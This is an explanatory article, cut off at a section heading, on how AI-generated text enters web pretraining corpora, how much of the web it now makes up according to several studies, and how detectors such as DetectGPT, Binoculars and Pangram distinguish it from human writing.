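# Detecting and filtering synthetic text from web-scale pretraining corpora

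## What is synthetic text, and how does it get into a training corpus?

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have published a great deal of it on the open web, alongside human writing and usually without a label. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. Developers collect training text from the same web, so the output of older models ends up in the training data of newer ones.

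During pretraining, a model works through a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The AI developer Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, but most of the assistant's information about the world and about how people write comes from the corpus. Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so developers use programs to select what goes into it.

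### Generated, edited and human text

Some articles are written entirely by a person and others are generated by a chatbot and posted unread, but a good deal of writing now falls between the two. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a writer who has a model correct only the grammar, a writer who accepts a model's outline but composes every sentence, and a writer who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and then rebuilds every paragraph. Schnell doubts that there is a single boundary between human and synthetic text. The ideas, structure, wording and revisions can each come from a different source, and different policies may reasonably draw the line in different places. *D2C-Routing* (2026), a paper on detecting mixed authorship, uses two of these dimensions, content and expression. This lets it separate a human's ideas in a model's wording from a model's ideas in a human's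 wording, which is impossible with a single score for "AI-likeness".

Even judged by wording alone, a text can be more or less synthetic. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measures the degree with an edit ratio, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the human original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. An untouched human text scores 0, and by convention a text that a model generated from scratch scores 1. *MixDetect* (2026) instead multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity, so a page with one heavily rewritten paragraph can receive the same score as a page lightly polished throughout.

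Shan and colleagues compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and fully AI-generated ones, and found that editing changes style in a different way from generation, not just to a lesser degree. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text (by about two standard deviations) and a more even spread of word frequencies (by about one). In edited text, vocabulary was only slightly more varied than in human text, and word frequencies were less evenly spread. On measures of style like these, edited text is easy to tell from generated text but much harder to tell from human text. The study used only three models for editing, all with open weights, and others may leave different traces.

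Any figure for the amount of synthetic text therefore depends on what the researchers chose to count. Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model generated or revised text on it, and they leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The definition at the head of this section excludes a human article in which a machine corrected a few commas, but includes a human draft that a model rephrased sentence by sentence. Many pages fall between these two cases, and no measurement will determine whether they should count as synthetic.

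### From web page to corpus

Suppose the owner of a small gardening site publishes an article on repotting orchids. The article would most likely enter a training corpus through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages and gives the archive away. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, produces a new snapshot roughly every month. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages, but the orchid article may not be among them. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Common Crawl deliberately does very little curation because some users, such as researchers who study hate speech, need material that curation would remove. It leaves the cleaning to whoever trains a model.

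The Allen Institute for AI describes its cleaning process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the open model of that name. The team started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which run to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents.

The work begins with text extraction, in which a program strips out the page's code and much of its clutter, leaving the article. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that models trained on the output of stricter extractors scored higher than those trained on Common Crawl's plain-text version.

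The Olmo team next used simple rules to drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A small classifier then identified each document's language, and the team kept only the English ones. These steps removed 84.6% of the collection and left 38.8 billion documents.

Many of those were copies, because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly and sites copy one another. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. Finally, removing long passages that recur across the collection, such as headers and footers, reduced the count to 9.7 billion. The team kept the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-duplicates, so if another site had republished the orchid article with light AI edits, that version could have replaced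 the original.

The next step is a quality filter, which is any rule or classifier that drops pages judged to be poor training text. The Olmo team scored every document and sorted the collection into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers. For the final step, mixing, the team trained many small models on different proportions of the material, used the results to predict the best blend, discarded low-scoring documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The finished corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers, code and mathematics. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to it, a little over 1% of the starting number.

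None of these steps checks who or what wrote a page. The rules treat the orchid article the same way whether the gardening site's owner wrote it from experience or pasted it from a chatbot. The way developers choose rules also gives them no reason to add one about authorship. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built its FineWeb corpus in 2024, it tested each candidate step by training two small models, one on data with the step applied and one on data without it. It kept the steps that raised scores on benchmark tasks.

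### Drift and deliberate synthetic data

Synthetic text that arrives this way enters the corpus without the developer asking for it. The developer does not know which model wrote it, what the prompt was, whether anyone checked it, or how much of it there is.

Developers also generate text on purpose to train models on it, and this is often called synthetic data too. After pretraining, the Olmo team trained its model in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources the team itself labels synthetic. For one of these sources, the team took the 7,500 problems in a mathematics training set and generated 100 similar problems from each. It also tested candidate datasets in short training runs and rejected four synthetic collections that did worse than ordinary web text. The developer therefore knows where such data came from, controls how much is used and can measure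 its effect. Because of these controls, good results with deliberate synthetic data are weak evidence about how a model will be affected by a quarter of the web's pages, unsorted, and experiments that show harm from unsorted text are equally weak evidence against careful generation.

### Why quality filters let synthetic text through

Synthetic text gets through quality filters when it lacks the flaws they measure. Simple rules catch menus, garbled pages, keyword spam and repeated lines, but a chatbot's article passes because it has full sentences, ordinary punctuation and few stray symbols.

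Learned filters score a whole page instead of checking it against a list of faults, but two of the best-known open ones were made with the help of language models. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to grade about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades and dropped every page that scored below 3, which was 92% of the dataset.

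For their DCLM corpus, Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier based on simple word statistics to separate good examples from ordinary web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10%. Their good examples were popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and a collection called OpenHermes 2.5. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English-French models, describes the OpenHermes material as synthetically generated instructions, and suggests that the resulting classifier may favour a short question followed by a direct answer and some brief reasoning. Chatbot replies also fit that description. A model trained on the filtered text scored 41.0 on a core set of benchmark tasks, against 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. The Olmo team reused the recipe and added two collections of chatbot conversations.

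This ancestry suggests, but does not prove, that the filters select for synthetic text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold (2025)* argues that such classifiers help by removing poor pages, and that the pages they keep do not especially resemble the good examples. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran a more direct test. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project rose more. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. At a cutoff of 3, between 5% and a little over 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though their originals had scored 2 or lower.

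Rewriting may have made some of those pages better to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people grade 100 documents by the same criteria, and the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. This suggests that the model grades generously, though the sample contained the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Either way, a page just below the cutoff can get into the corpus because a language model rewrote it.

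Some opponents of AI plant machine-generated pages for crawlers to collect. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran text of this kind through rebuilt versions of three complete open pipelines: FineWeb, DCLM and the older C4, which relies on simple rules. About 70% of the planted text documents they checked by hand contained errors. The table gives the share of each kind of text that made it through the pipelines.

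| Kind of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted generated text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb and C4 let through more of the planted text than of the ordinary web, mostly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English and these pipelines discard the rest. Among English pages alone, the ordinary survival rates would be roughly 31% for FineWeb and 54% for C4, so the planted text survived at about the same rate as the rest of the English web under C4 and at a clearly lower rate under FineWeb. Most of FineWeb's removals came from a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, rather than from detecting that the text was generated or wrong. The same rule removes genuine technical documentation, which the planted text resembles,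 at an even higher rate. DCLM's near-zero survival rate is no more reassuring, because that pipeline rejects almost everything and kept only 1.2% of pages already in the finished FineWeb corpus.

The learned classifiers did worse when Zhang and colleagues applied them on their own. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the planted text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the planted text a mean score of 1.21 and genuine FineWeb pages a mean of 1.14, both well below its cutoff of 3. Genre probably explains some of this, since text that looks like documentation also looks educational. The planted text was also more predictable to a language model than real web text, so a filter that keeps predictable pages would have favoured it too. These rates describe one unusual source of generated text,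 and ordinary chatbot articles might pass more or less often.

Removing synthetic text from a corpus therefore requires a separate tool, and Hugging Face wrote in 2024 that it knew of no foolproof one. There are four candidates. A detector is a classifier that scores how likely it is that a model wrote a given text. A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's operator places in the model's word choices, and that anyone with the key can test for. Provenance records show who or what made a text, where and when. A date cutoff keeps only text known to exist before a chosen day, such as the release of ChatGPT. Whether any of them is worth using depends on how accurately it separates synthetic from human text on real web pages, and on how much harm the synthetic text would do if it stayed in.

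## How much of the web is now synthetic text?

A Common Crawl snapshot from August 2026 includes both pages published the week before and pages unchanged since 2009, which chatbots cannot have written. The share of synthetic text is therefore lower in the whole snapshot (the stock) than among newly published pages (the flow). Some estimates seem to contradict each other because one measures the stock and the other the flow. A developer who trains on a snapshot is training on the stock, and the flow indicates how the synthetic share of the stock is changing.

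### Every page in a crawl

The estimate of 24% for August 2026 measures the stock. Visokay and colleagues based it on 5.1 million pages from all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they ranked the domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains that link to a domain, and divided them into six tiers. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the most central tier, sampled domains at random from the other tiers, and then drew pages at random within each chosen domain. They sampled this way because a plain random sample would have contained very few pages from heavily linked sites. To correct the resulting imbalance, they weighted each kind of page by its actual share of the snapshot. About 58% of captured pages met their 500-character minimum, which is roughly 80 English words.

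Prevalence, the true share of synthetic pages, has grown faster over time. It rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. Among English-only pages, it had reached 32.8% by August 2026.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) reports a much lower figure. Pew randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, then ran the text through Open Pangram, a freely available detector from Pangram that Visokay and colleagues also used as their main detector. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026.

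### New pages only

Between 10% and 15% of the pages in the same sample had a publication date in their code. Among the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 35%. Pew Research Center warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured the flow more directly. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled web addresses that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time. They allowed one address per host, so large and small sites counted equally. They then ran a commercial version of Pangram's detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, provided it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classed about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

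The match with Pew's 35% is partly coincidental. Pew measured the share of pages dated since November 2022, including the early months when few people were publishing chatbot text. Dolezal and colleagues measured the share of hosts among the newest sites in a single period. The archive also sometimes finds old pages late, so the date of first capture only approximates the date of publication.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, released in May 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share of mostly machine-written articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026)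 counts sites that consist mostly of generated text. They made up 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022, 25.0% in early 2025 and 20.9% in early 2026. These site figures are lower bounds, because the detector that He and Govindan had the resources to run misses text from newer models.

Graphite's plateau is hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues measured in the synthetic share of existing pages. If half of all new pages are synthetic and that proportion holds steady, the share of existing pages should keep rising towards one half, but more and more slowly as the gap narrows. One possible explanation is that Graphite looked only at articles with a date and the right markup, while generated text may have spread later to other kinds of page, such as a plumber's list of services. Faster turnover of pages in the crawl would have a similar effect. None of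 these studies tests either explanation.

### From flag rate to prevalence

All of these figures start from a detector's flags, and detectors make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human pages and miss some synthetic ones. The share of pages that a detector flags is therefore a sum of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

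Sensitivity is the share of synthetic texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Solving for prevalence gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detects about 72.5% of fully generated English text from outside its training data and flags 4.5% of the English pages in their sample from before 2022. If a detector with those rates flags 200 of 1,000 English pages, the prevalence of synthetic text is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 22.8%. The detector catches about 165 of the 228 synthetic pages and wrongly flags about 35 of the 772 human pages, for a total of 200.

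In this example the raw flag rate was too low, but it can also be too high. If the detector had flagged only 50 of the 1,000 pages, nearly all of them would have been false alarms, and the formula would give a prevalence of 0.7% rather than 5%. With these error rates, false alarms and missed synthetic pages cancel out at a prevalence of about 14%. An uncorrected series, such as Pew's or that of Dolezal and colleagues, can therefore overstate the amount of synthetic text in early years and understate it in later ones.

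Visokay and colleagues build the same relation into a larger statistical model, which lets the false-positive rate differ by page language, length, domain type and centrality. For pages containing English, the model also uses the result from a second detector that works on a different principle.

### Old crawls as a control

The formula needs accurate error rates, and rates measured on clean test sets do not carry over well to web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cutoff to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard English test set. At that cutoff, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of real English web pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. These false positives clustered within web domains, so the detector was probably reacting to site templates rather than to the prose. With the 1% rate, the worked example would have given an estimate of 26.6% instead of 22.8%.

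The higher rates come from old crawls. Hardly anyone was publishing text from capable language models before 2022, so practically every flag on a page from an earlier snapshot is a false alarm. Visokay and colleagues therefore used the 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as a control. The old pages come from the same archive as the new ones and go through the same text extraction, so they contain the same menus, templates and odd formatting that cause detector errors. Graphite tested its three detectors on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8%.

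Some of the flagged old pages could have been synthetic, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed. Visokay and colleagues checked this by running Pangram's more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

Old crawls contain almost no synthetic text, so they cannot be used to measure a detector's sensitivity. That requires labelled text, and on labelled collections that Open Pangram had not trained on, its sensitivity for English ranged from 66% to 100%. Old crawls also cannot show whether a detector still behaves the same way on pages from 2026, so Visokay and colleagues let its error rates shift once, after the control period. Their 95% interval for the synthetic share in August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%, and the estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2% when they vary other details of the model.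 Without the shift in error rates, the estimate rises to 27.7% and the model fits the data much worse.

In a smaller trial in which the false-positive rate could drift from one snapshot to the next, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed. When flags become more common, either synthetic text has increased or the detector has begun to mistake more human pages for synthetic ones, and the flags alone are not enough to tell which. A steady drift would require human writing on the web to look more machine-made every month, which seems a less plausible explanation than the spread of chatbots. Still, the narrow interval depends on assuming that the detector's behaviour changed only once.

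### Why two studies of English pages differ threefold

Pew's estimate of 10% and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% both describe English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, and both rely mainly on Open Pangram. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because it is well under one percentage point for a random sample of 10,000 pages. Weighting doesn't explain it either, because Visokay and colleagues weighted their sample to match the real mix of pages, which a simple random sample reproduces by design.

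Error correction accounts for a few points of the difference. With a false-positive rate of 1%, roughly what Pew's early snapshots show, and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the formula raises Pew's 10% to 12.6%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector caught fewer than three in ten synthetic pages.

The teams also set different cutoffs. Open Pangram scores each text between 0 and 1, and Pew counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher as synthetic, a cutoff it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. The effect of such choices shows in the old snapshots, which contained almost no synthetic text. Pew's set-up flagged about 1% of English pages there, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5%, or roughly 3% after allowing for the extra central sites in their sample. The teams also gave the detector different text, so this gap can't be attributed to the cutoff alone. A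 more lenient cutoff would catch more lightly edited pages today as well.

The best-supported explanation for the gap is that the two studies chose pages and prepared their text differently. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which includes menus and footers along with the article, and it does not mention a minimum length. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with too little of it. If English pages pass their length rule at the same 58% rate as pages in general, and every page that fails is human-written, then 32.8% of eligible pages is 19% of all English pages. They calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted every captured page and skipped the extraction, but they do not show how they got this range. Pew's 10% is below it, although Visokay and colleagues write that the range brackets Pew's figure.

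Several smaller differences could explain the rest. Menus and footers may make a generated article harder to detect, and Pew's English pages may include some that Visokay and colleagues class as bilingual. Adding all the bilingual pages would lower their English figure from 32.8% to about 28%. Running the detector both ways on the same pages would show how much each choice matters, but neither paper reports such a test.

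The higher figure is more relevant to someone building an English corpus from a recent snapshot. Pipelines like those behind Olmo 3 and DCLM also extract the main text and discard very short pages, so their pages resemble the ones Visokay and colleagues counted. Pew's figure is closer to the share in the raw archive.

### Where the synthetic text is

The two studies agree much more closely on which sites have the most synthetic text. The table compares their figures by top-level domain.

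| Domain type | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, corrected, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, English pages, uncorrected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Pew's detector flagged around half a percent of .edu and .gov pages before ChatGPT existed, so its current figures for them are barely above its false-positive rate. Differences in the kinds of pages these American institutions publish explain only part of their gap with .com. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted every domain type to the same mix of languages, page lengths and centrality, the .com figure fell to 26.4%, while .gov and .edu rose only to 7.5% and 7.0%. The adjusted .gov and .edu estimates rely heavily on extrapolation.

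Synthetic pages were also more common on sites that are less central in the web's link graph. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages were synthetic in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, compared with 27.5% in the least central tier. The two least-linked tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, supplied 79% of the growth since December 2021, only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of all eligible pages.

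Commerce seems to be a large part of why sites publish generated text. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, for 79.6% of the sites dominated by generated text and 59.9% of the others. Many belonged to local businesses such as plumbers and clinics.

The synthetic share also varies by language, but the evidence is weaker. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English are synthetic, about half the English rate. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the synthetic texts in their non-English test collection, and under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%. The English rate is higher under all of these assumptions, but the exact size of the gap is still uncertain.

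A developer could use this pattern to avoid synthetic text without a detector, but would have to discard most pages. In the control sample, .edu and .gov sites supplied less than 3% of the English pages. Dropping the two least-linked tiers would remove 70.5% of the eligible pages, and prevalence in the remaining tiers has still risen by about 16 points since December 2021. It would also remove most of what small businesses, local clubs and hobbyists have written themselves. The pattern is more useful for deciding where to run a detector first, since it will find far more synthetic text per page on little-linked .com pages than on university sites.

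The synthetic share also depends heavily on the age of the snapshots. Growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 16% of English pages were synthetic in January 2025, half the share in August 2026. A corpus that pools snapshots up to the end of 2024, as Olmo 3's does, therefore contains much less synthetic text than one built from the latest crawl. Page length matters as well, because models train on tokens rather than pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more are synthetic, compared with 15.2% of those under 150. Part of that difference may arise because detectors miss more synthetic text in short pages, which the researchers' statistical model does not account for. If most of the difference is real, synthetic text makes up a larger share of a snapshot's words than of its pages.

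## How do detectors tell synthetic text from human text?

Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors, Binoculars and Open Pangram, on the English pages in their sample. Binoculars tests how well a pair of ordinary language models can predict the words on a page, so it needs no examples of synthetic text. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled human and synthetic texts. Most other detectors resemble one of these. A few instead examine how a page is organised, compute statistics for a whole collection at once, or have a model rewrite the text.

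### Predictable words

A chatbot generates text by repeatedly choosing a token that it gives a fairly high probability. Language models learn from similar data, so a second model can usually predict this text well too. People choose less predictable words. The simplest detector therefore runs a text through a language model, averages the log probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, and flags the text if the average is above a cutoff. According to *DetectGPT* (2023), this was then the most common zero-shot test, which requires no training on labelled examples.

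With its sign reversed, the same average is the text's log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is 1.21 and the perplexity is 3.4. The model predicts the passage about as well as if there were 3.4 equally likely options for each token. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

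But perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer is predictable given the request. A detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together, so the text looks human. Conversely, a standard recipe written out by a person is predictable, so it looks synthetic.

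### Comparing a text with its alternatives

*DetectGPT* reduces the effect of the subject by comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself. A gap-filling model called T5 first makes small changes to the passage. A second language model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version, and the detector subtracts:

score = log p(original) − average log p(altered versions)

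DetectGPT scores a passage by comparing its probability under a language model with that of slightly altered versions. If a language model wrote the passage, the wording is probably near a local peak of probability, where almost any change makes it less likely, so the score is positive. Human wording is usually not at a peak, so some changes make it more probable and others less, and the score is close to zero. This is known as the curvature test because the probability surface has negative curvature around a peak. The test is slow because it needs many altered versions of each text. Emi and Spero (2024) used 100 per text when they ran DetectGPT for comparison in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*.

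*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaces the altered versions with a calculation. When a model scores a text, it produces probabilities for every token that could have come next at each position, not only for the one that did. The method uses them to work out what log-probability a randomly drawn token would have on average, and compares that with the actual token:

score = (log p(text) − expected log p) / standard deviation

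Suppose that at one position the model gives three possible words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A random draw has an expected log-probability of −0.90. If the text contains the most likely word, its log-probability is −0.51, which adds 0.39 to the numerator. The least likely word would subtract 1.40. Text that consistently contains likely words therefore gets a high score.

The score is defined so that text sampled at random from the scoring model's own probabilities would average zero. The test therefore relies on chatbots favouring likely words more consistently than such sampling would, which they do in practice. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,400 pairs of texts from 12 generators and found a mean score of 1.43 for synthetic text and about zero for human text.

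The calculation needs the full list of probabilities at each position, and companies that sell access to their models often reveal only part of it. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part, so a proprietary model can serve as the scorer.

Stock phrases weaken all of these tests. People and chatbots both write "propose an efficient framework", and a model predicts the phrase easily whoever wrote it. Averaging over every token therefore dilutes the evidence from the words that differ. In one set of news texts, Guo and colleagues found that the gap between human and synthetic word choices was 3.5 times as wide at the least predictable positions as at the highly predictable ones. When they scored only the least predictable tokens, the mean score for synthetic text rose from 1.43 to 2.18, while the mean for human text stayed near zero. They also measure how widely the model's probabilities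 are spread at those positions. Swapping one word for an unusual synonym can greatly change that word's log-probability but barely affects the spread. The same reasoning suggests that menus, legal notices and sales phrases on web pages make detection harder, although Guo and colleagues' experiments used cleaner text.

### The Binoculars ratio

Binoculars deals with the capybara problem by estimating how predictable any text on that subject would be. It uses two closely related models with the same vocabulary, by default Falcon-7B and its chat version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The score divides the text's log-perplexity under the chat version by a quantity that Hans and colleagues call log cross-perplexity:

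log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × sum over positions of [ sum over all tokens v of p₁(v) × log p₂(v) ]

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

In this formula, p₁ is Falcon-7B's prediction at a position and p₂ is the chat version's. The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under the chat version. The denominator measures how improbable Falcon-7B's predicted words are under the chat version at the same positions. An odd subject, such as a capybara's telescope, raises both numbers because even machine-written text about it is hard to predict. Human writing raises mainly the numerator.

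In the table, the row for the chatbot's capybara text uses the log-perplexity (2.20) and score (0.73) that Hans and colleagues report for a GPT-4 answer. Dividing the log-perplexity by the score gives a denominator of about 3.0. The other three rows are invented for comparison.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on repotting orchids | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
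| Person on repotting orchids | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot on an astrophysicist capybara | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Person on an astrophysicist capybara | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

No cutoff on perplexity alone sorts these four texts correctly. Flagging everything below 1.8 misses the chatbot's capybara text. Raising the cutoff to 2.3 catches that text but also flags the orchid article, which a person wrote. The published cutoff for the ratio, 0.901, separates the two chatbot texts from the two human ones.

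The Binoculars score measures how likely a similar language model would be to produce a text, which doesn't always indicate who wrote it. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have seen it so often that they have largely memorised it. Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, and three fell on the machine side of the cutoff. They point out that this may be acceptable for catching plagiarism but is undesirable for removing synthetic text from a training corpus, where the filter would discard some of the most widely quoted human writing. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35 and pass as human, so Binoculars can't also be used to filter out garbled pages.

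Detection also depends on how well the scoring models handle the text's language. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars misses much of the synthetic text in languages that are scarce in Common Crawl, and they suspect that a stronger multilingual pair of models would do better. Changing the pair requires a new cutoff but no retraining. *SPADE* (2026) still uses Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as baselines, running each with three pairs of models, including newer ones from the Llama and Qwen families. It also includes NTS, a recent zero-shot test that scores a text at a high and a low temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities) and uses the difference between the scores to detect synthetic text.

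### Classifiers trained on matched pairs

What a supervised classifier learns depends largely on its training examples. If a developer collected human restaurant reviews and asked a chatbot for assorted essays, the classifier would learn to separate reviews from essays. Emi and Spero avoid this by generating a "synthetic mirror" of each human text. For a review, they ask a model for another review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length. For a student essay, they first ask for a title that fits the essay and then for a new essay with that title. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which pushes the model towards the original's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart.

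They then remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because the classifier would otherwise learn to rely almost entirely on them. The human texts all date from 2021 or earlier, for the same reason that Visokay and colleagues used old crawls as a control.

Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents, but adding random examples stopped helping after roughly 40,000 per kind of text. Most pairs are easy, and an example that the classifier already gets right teaches it almost nothing. They therefore search for difficult human texts, in a procedure known as hard negative mining:

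1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the large pool of human texts. Every flag is an error, because the pool contains no synthetic text.
3. Take a random sample of these false positives and generate a mirror of each.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, and train again.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

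The new mirrors stop the classifier from learning that every text of a difficult kind is human. If formulaic product reviews cause false alarms, the next round of training includes formulaic reviews from both sources, so the classifier has to use some other difference. The gains carried over to emails, which Emi and Spero had deliberately left out of the training set, and the false-positive rate there fell from 6.6% to practically zero. Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025), in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, also search for the synthetic texts with the largest errors and add their human counterparts.

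### Predicting the degree of editing

A classifier that can only label text as human or synthetic has no good label for a human draft that a chatbot has polished. Labeling each word can help when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, but not when a model rephrases the person's paragraph, because both contributed to every sentence. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts how much a model changed a text. Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3 series use this method.

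The training data starts with human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before 2022. Three commercial language models edited these texts, following instructions from a set of 303 that ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting completely. For each pair, Thai and colleagues converted both versions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how far apart they were:

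degree of editing = 1 − cosine similarity(original, edited version)

Thai and colleagues then trained a language model, EditLens, to predict this number from the edited version alone. The original of a web page isn't available, so EditLens in effect predicts the average amount of editing behind texts that read like that page. They also tried measuring the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original, which worked about as well. Three people judged which of two edited versions had changed more, and their judgments agreed moderately well with both measures.

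A detector of this kind could mistakenly react to any revision. To check, Thai and colleagues had a model edit synthetic texts, and the mean score barely changed (−0.05), whereas one round of AI editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38. When human experts edited synthetic text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases. EditLens therefore seems to track machine wording. In tests with the writing assistant Grammarly, the instruction "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

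Developers filtering a corpus can choose the detector score above which they treat text as synthetic. The *Pangram 3.3* model card (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) labels scores up to 0.25 as human and scores from 0.75 as AI, with light and moderate assistance in between. A developer could drop only the text labeled AI, or everything not labeled human. According to the card, false alarms are more likely for lists, instruction manuals, templated writing and reference sections, all of which are common on the web.

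A single score for a whole page doesn't show which parts were edited. *MixDetect* scores each word, and its page-level totals agree closely with those of EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two versions). *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports better detection of the boundaries between human and machine passages. In principle, word-level scores would let a developer cut a generated paragraph and keep the rest of the page.

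### What classifiers learn, and why they go out of date

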